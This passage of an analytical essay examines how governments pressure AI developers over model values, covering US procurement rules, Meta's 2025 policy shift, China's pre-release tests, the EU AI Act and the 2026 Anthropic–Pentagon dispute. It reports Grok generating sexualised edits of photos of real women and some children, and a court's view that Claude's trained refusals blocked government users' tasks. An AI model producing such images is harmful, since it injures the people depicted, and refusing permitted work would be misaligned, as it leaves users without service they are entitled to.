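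Coercion is also hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' efforts to have posts about Covid-19 and elections removed. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing because they could not trace particular removals to the officials. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. Someone suing over a chatbot's answers would face the same problem. The developer could more easily show what officials had said to it, but it may prefer to comply quietly if it hopes for federal contracts or worries about an investigation.

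This leaves purchasing as the safest legal tool for a government that wants to influence a model's values, since it has wide freedom to choose what its own staff use. But in 2013 the Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS, because the condition reached beyond the programme the government was funding. By the same reasoning, an agency could specify how its own copy of a model behaves but probably could not require the developer to change the model for everyone else.

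Informal pressure continues regardless. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the heads of Google, OpenAI and Meta about bias in their chatbots. Missouri was one of the two states that had complained in *Murthy* about officials pressuring technology companies. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative group, credits two of its own reports with prompting Bailey's investigation.

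### Meta in January 2025

A company can move towards a new governing coalition before anyone orders it to, as Meta did. On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. Meta also relaxed its rules on speech about immigration and gender, allowing users to describe gay and transgender people as mentally ill.

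Zuckerberg said that the old system had made too many mistakes and censored too much, and that the election felt like a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. He had complained the previous August that Biden administration officials had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, so by his account Meta was escaping political pressure.

Critics thought Meta was giving in to pressure from the other side. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and Meta faced an April trial in a federal antitrust case that could have broken it up. When a reporter asked whether Meta had changed its policy in response to his threats, Trump said, "Probably." Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily.

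Both explanations may be partly right, but Zuckerberg's does not explain the timing very well. Meta could have ended fact-checking in any year since 2016, but did so two months after an election that its critics won. This looks like the behaviour Epstein, Knight and Martin attribute to justices who adapt before politicians punish them.

Meta is less likely to have been following the public. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 65 percent of adults said technology companies should restrict false information online even if this limited freedom of information, though Republicans were far less supportive than Democrats. The comparison is imperfect because people can want restrictions and still distrust fact-checkers, but the survey provides no evidence that a majority was demanding the change.

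Meta's AI policy moved in the same direction. When it announced Llama 4 in April 2025, three months before the order on woke AI, it said that leading models had historically "leaned left" and that the new model did so less. In August it settled a lawsuit with the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the attack on the US Capitol, and made him an adviser on political bias. Llama 4 still came last by a wide margin in Anthropic's test of even-handedness that November, so a company that is eager to please a government may still fail to produce the model that government wants.

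### China's test before release

The Chinese government directly requires AI developers to uphold particular values, whereas American officials can only encourage them to do so. Since August 2023, anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must ensure that its content upholds "core socialist values" and does not, for example, encourage people to overthrow the state. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it launches.

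A technical standard from 2024 sets out how developers should test for this. They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and update it regularly. They draw at least 1,000 questions from this bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two more tests, each with a bank of at least 500 questions, check refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of the ones it ought to answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making its model avoid politics. Officials then run their own tests.

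China's government puts stronger and more precise pressure on what models say than any other. It enforces the Communist Party's opinion, since the Party decides what the core values require. It is very hard to find out how far the Chinese public agrees, because people may not answer sensitive questions honestly. A majority may well support the bans on obscene or discriminatory content, but the rules don't depend on that support.

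The effect seems concentrated on subjects the party cares about, since Chinese models answered Barmettler's Swiss questionnaire much as Western ones did. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is not a neutral source, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading official Chinese narratives four times as often as American models.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presses developers mostly over risk and transparency. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever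 is higher.

A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four risks for every signatory to examine: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These affect what a model should refuse or how it may treat users, but they don't cover what it should say about abortion or immigration. But the Act's definition of serious risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", which the Commission could perhaps stretch to cover political slant.

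The Act has a broader democratic basis than Trump's order. The European Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the member states' governments then approved it. That broad basis also makes it harder to change than an executive order, which an American president can withdraw with a signature. The Act would bind developers even if opinion in several member states turned against it.

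### Grok's sexualised images

Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok did so on a huge scale and posted many of the results publicly, and governments reacted within days.

| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | French ministers report images to prosecutors; India gives X 72 hours to act |
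| 8 | The European Commission orders X to preserve documents about Grok |
| 9 | X limits image generation in replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Britain's communications regulator opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California opens an investigation; X says Grok will no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

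X announced a real change twelve days after the first formal complaints. The advertisers who left X had failed to bring back its old moderation rules, but governments could block X or Grok nationwide and threaten heavy fines.

Regulators and the public almost certainly agreed. In 2025 the US House of Representatives had voted 409–2 for a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI. Because regulators, politicians, journalists and ordinary users were all demanding the same thing, it is hard to know whose pressure X responded to.

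The change was also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok's chatbot afterwards still got sexualised images in 45 of their first 55 attempts, although the surge of such images on X itself had subsided. Officials' pressure works best on what a model posts in public, because they can see that much more easily than what it produces in private.

### Counterparts in the politics of courts

Each of these instruments resembles one of the ways in which politicians control judges, though none matches exactly.

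| Pressure on developers | Nearest counterpart for courts | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on government purchases | Control of a court's budget | A developer can earn its living from other customers |
| Informal threats | Court-curbing bills that never pass | Bills are public, but threats to a company may stay private |
| China's approval before release | Choosing the judges | The state can withdraw approval, while many judges have secure terms |
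| The AI Act's duties and fines | Rewriting a statute after a ruling | The Commission enforces the new text itself, instead of leaving its meaning to the body it wants to restrain |
| Blocking a service | Removing a category of cases from a court | One ministry can do it within days |

Governments can use most of these forms of pressure faster than they can change a court. Trump issued the order on woke AI six months into his term, and no Supreme Court seat had opened in that time. This speed makes developers more responsive than judges to the coalition in power, but it may also force them to reverse course after every change of government.

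### When governments disagree

Courts have more freedom when lawmakers disagree, but developers don't gain the same freedom when governments disagree, because each government can fine a developer, block it or stop buying from it on its own. Developers do have some protection, since each government mostly controls only its own market and a large company can afford to lose a small market.

If one country bans sexual deepfakes and another merely tolerates them, a developer can satisfy both by following the stricter rule everywhere. The law scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the stricter rule is European. This approach works well for refusals but badly for contested questions of fact. A model cannot both give a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, as the American principle of truth-seeking would require, and refuse to discuss it.

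A developer facing government pressure may stay out of a market or offer different versions of its product in different places. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and in 2024 Meta withheld one of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. X chose to vary its product by location in January 2026, when it promised to block some kinds of image generation only where they were illegal.

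The American government has made it riskier for developers to follow foreign rules in a model that Americans also use. M-26-04 lets agencies ask vendors about changes they made for other governments. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned Google's parent company, Meta, Microsoft and others that they might break American law if they censored Americans to satisfy European or British rules. The safest response for developers is to apply each government's demands only within its own territory.

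Even within one country, governments can press developers in different directions. On the day the budget office issued M-26-04, Trump signed another order attacking state AI laws. In it, he complained that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Developers cannot easily sell a separate model in each state, so they have more reason to lobby for a single national rule than to satisfy fifty legislatures.

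A developer can make a separate version for a country cheaply if a system prompt or a filter is enough, but retraining the model is expensive. Small countries are therefore likely to get a version shaped mainly by the demands of larger markets. Indonesia and Malaysia succeeded against Grok partly because India, Britain and the EU wanted much the same thing. A small country whose majority held an unusual view could block a model, but would have much less chance of getting one that reflected that view.

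## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

A government can push a developer in one direction while customers push in another. This happened in early 2026, when the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with Claude, and some users left ChatGPT because OpenAI took a military contract in Anthropic's place.

### The contract and the ultimatum

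American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's rules for military work were looser than its public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

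That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "all lawful uses" clause. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

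Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

### What each side wanted

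In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. American law lets the government buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that some mass surveillance is lawful only because the law has not caught up with the technology. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, saying that they might one day be vital to national defence but that today's models are not reliable enough to control them.

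The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted by DW, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a private company having a say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. A commander can't easily plan an operation if a supplier might refuse permission in the middle of it.

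AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that "those most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war. Hegseth likewise contrasted the president with "unelected tech executives". These arguments are very close to the traditional countermajoritarian difficulty, with a company in place of the judges. They leave open whether Anthropic was countermajoritarian in the literal sense that most Americans disagreed with it.

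### The blacklisting

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He formally designated the company under two laws on 3 March. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies were removing Claude.

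The lost contract mattered little by itself, since it was worth at most $25 million a quarter on average and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. The ban on contractors was the bigger threat, because many large companies sell to the military. Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

Officials still kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. In April, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited in the court's order.

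### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the blacklisting, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract allows "all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had rejected. The contract also says the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and will not be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

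OpenAI argued that this protected people better than Anthropic's contract had, because OpenAI would run the model in the cloud with its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff. It also told the government it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim that the deal ruled out mass surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had described. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The update didn't change the weapons clause, which still depends on what existing law and policy require.

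The Pentagon gave OpenAI a written limit on surveillance within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. The two limits differed, since OpenAI's is tied to applicable law from its opening words. Even so, the OpenAI agreement makes it more plausible that the Pentagon could tolerate such a limit and objected instead to who had demanded it and how publicly.

OpenAI said it added the wording to make its principles clear. The change came two days after a surge of protest, so pressure from users may well have contributed, along with criticism from journalists and people in the industry.

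### How many users left?

The most quoted figure comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February. That is about four times the usual number. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 deleted it that Saturday. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) describes an "unprecedented consumer exodus", but the 295 percent is a growth rate and doesn't show what share of users deleted the app.

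IBTimes UK also gives the app's "average daily churn" as 9 percent. This can't mean that 9 percent of users leave each day, because ChatGPT would then lose half of them in about a week.

Installations of ChatGPT fell 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday. Claude's downloads rose 37 percent on the Friday and 51 percent on the Saturday, when it became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. But Claude was already growing quickly. It had ranked 42nd in Apple's store before its Super Bowl advertisements in February and had been in the top ten since, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Its active free users had increased by more than 60 percent since the start of the year.

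The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million pledges by 5 March, but people who pledged may not have cancelled their accounts. Even if every pledge came from an active user who left permanently, ChatGPT would have lost only about one in 600 of its 900 million weekly users.

ChatGPT lost ground in the following months, both in PYMNTS's figures for global users and in YouGov's surveys of Americans. The timing fits either a boycott or stronger competition, and neither set of figures can separate the two. It has not been established whether the protest cost OpenAI any lasting revenue.

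### Business customers and investors

Business customers reacted to the government more than to Anthropic's values. More than 100 of them contacted Anthropic about the designation, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and defence contractors began reconsidering their use of Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. These details come from Anthropic's statements to the court, but the government did not dispute them. Worry about losing government work was reason enough for these customers to react this way, even if they agreed with Anthropic about surveillance.

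According to Anthropic, investors had similar worries at first. A few openly sided with the company. The docket published in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation among Anthropic's supporters in court, but both pursue social causes and are not typical shareholders.

The stock market offering in November was a better test. Anthropic had warned buyers that the Pentagon dispute was a risk, and an appeals court had upheld one of the designations less than two months earlier. Investors still bought the shares in huge numbers, without requiring Anthropic to change its policy. They may have admired the company's stand, or they may have thought that military sales were a small part of its future.

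### Whose side was the public on?

Several pollsters asked about the dispute while it was happening, mostly for organisations with a stake in AI policy. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, which published the results as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Morning Consult also surveyed another 2,200 adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), one of whose officers had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. The campaign group Demand Progress (2026) published a third poll.

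| Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,976 adults, February | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons? | 53% yes; 29% say they must give the military full access |
| 1,976 adults, February | Is penalising Anthropic justified? | 47% call it government overreach; 29% call it necessary |
| 2,200 adults, March | What should the government do if a company refuses these two uses? | 41% negotiate; 16% ban it from doing business in the US; 12% require the uses; 31% unsure |
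| 1,251 likely voters, March | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| 1,251 likely voters, March | And for analysing Americans' personal data? | 66% no |

The evidence is strongest on surveillance. Sixty-six percent of respondents, including 52 percent of Republicans, opposed compelled access to analyse personal data. In the February poll, 70 percent agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution (ITIF, 2026).

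Opinion on autonomous weapons depends more on the question asked. In the same poll, 75 percent thought AI was too unreliable to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Only 21 percent wanted to deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent supported researching them without deploying them, a position close to Amodei's. In 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that majorities in both parties favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. But when Gallup asked about developing such weapons for use in conflicts with other countries, 48 percent were opposed.

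Neither side of the dispute had a clear majority. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Only 53 percent favoured the companies on the question closest to the point at issue, who should decide, and that poll was taken before the designation. Most Americans probably agreed with Anthropic's limit on surveillance and shared its doubts about autonomous weapons, but the polls don't establish that most wanted a company to be able to impose those limits on the military. None of these polls found anywhere near half of respondents supporting the punishment.

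### Two courts, two designations

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation, along with Trump's order to agencies and the ban on contractors. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

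Their final decisions were even further apart.

| Question | Lin, 27 August | Appeals court majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Was Anthropic the kind of risk the law covers? | No | Yes |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, because Anthropic was not heard before the penalties took effect | Yes, because Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion |

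Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, relied heavily on the government's own words. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models. She held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for criticizing it, and that the law gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from doing business with Anthropic that was unrelated to their Pentagon work.

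Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the appeals court's 2–1 majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Both are Trump appointees (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), which is at least consistent with Dahl's emphasis on appointments. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that Anthropic's restrictions had already stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.

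Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law for suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

The two courts' findings about the technology are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. As Lin found, Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it, but any refusals it has trained into the model remain, which worried Katsas. On the majority's reasoning, a developer's value choices can themselves be a security risk to a customer that disagrees with them. That reasoning could extend beyond the refusals in this case to others that hinder the military.

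On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not acted by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it for their other business.

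### Which pressure won?

Anthropic kept both limits, so the government's pressure failed to change that one developer's values. But the Pentagon got most of what it wanted by changing suppliers. Constantin reports that by September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Presidents deal with courts in a similar way, since replacing a judge usually works better than trying to change the judge's mind. The Pentagon needed only about seven months, though, whereas a president may wait years for a vacancy.

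In June Trump extended the principle to other developers in a memo that required them to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract was small, other customers wanted Claude, and a judge blocked the most expensive part of the punishment within a month. Had the ban on contractors stayed in force, keeping the limits could have cost many times more. A developer that relied on military sales, or whose shareholders could replace its leaders, might have given in before any court ruled. Anthropic's most important protection was legal, and politicians face no similar obstacle when they wait to replace a judge who retires.

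The dispute also shows that strong pressure can be unpopular. The president and one cabinet member imposed the harshest penalties without a vote in Congress, and the polls suggest that fewer than a third of adults wanted them. Users who left ChatGPT pushed OpenAI roughly towards the majority view on surveillance, but they were a small, self-selected group, and the people who join the next boycott may not share the majority's view.

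The dispute is a poor guide to what would happen in an argument over what a model says. Anthropic's limits were two sentences in a contract, and both sides argued about them in public for weeks, so users, investors and pollsters knew what was at stake. A model's slant on abortion or immigration is spread over millions of private conversations, so neither a defence secretary nor boycotters can point to a clause that contains it. Even on permitted uses, two developers that professed the same two limits responded differently to the same government. Anthropic lost the customer, while OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and negotiated the wording afterwards.
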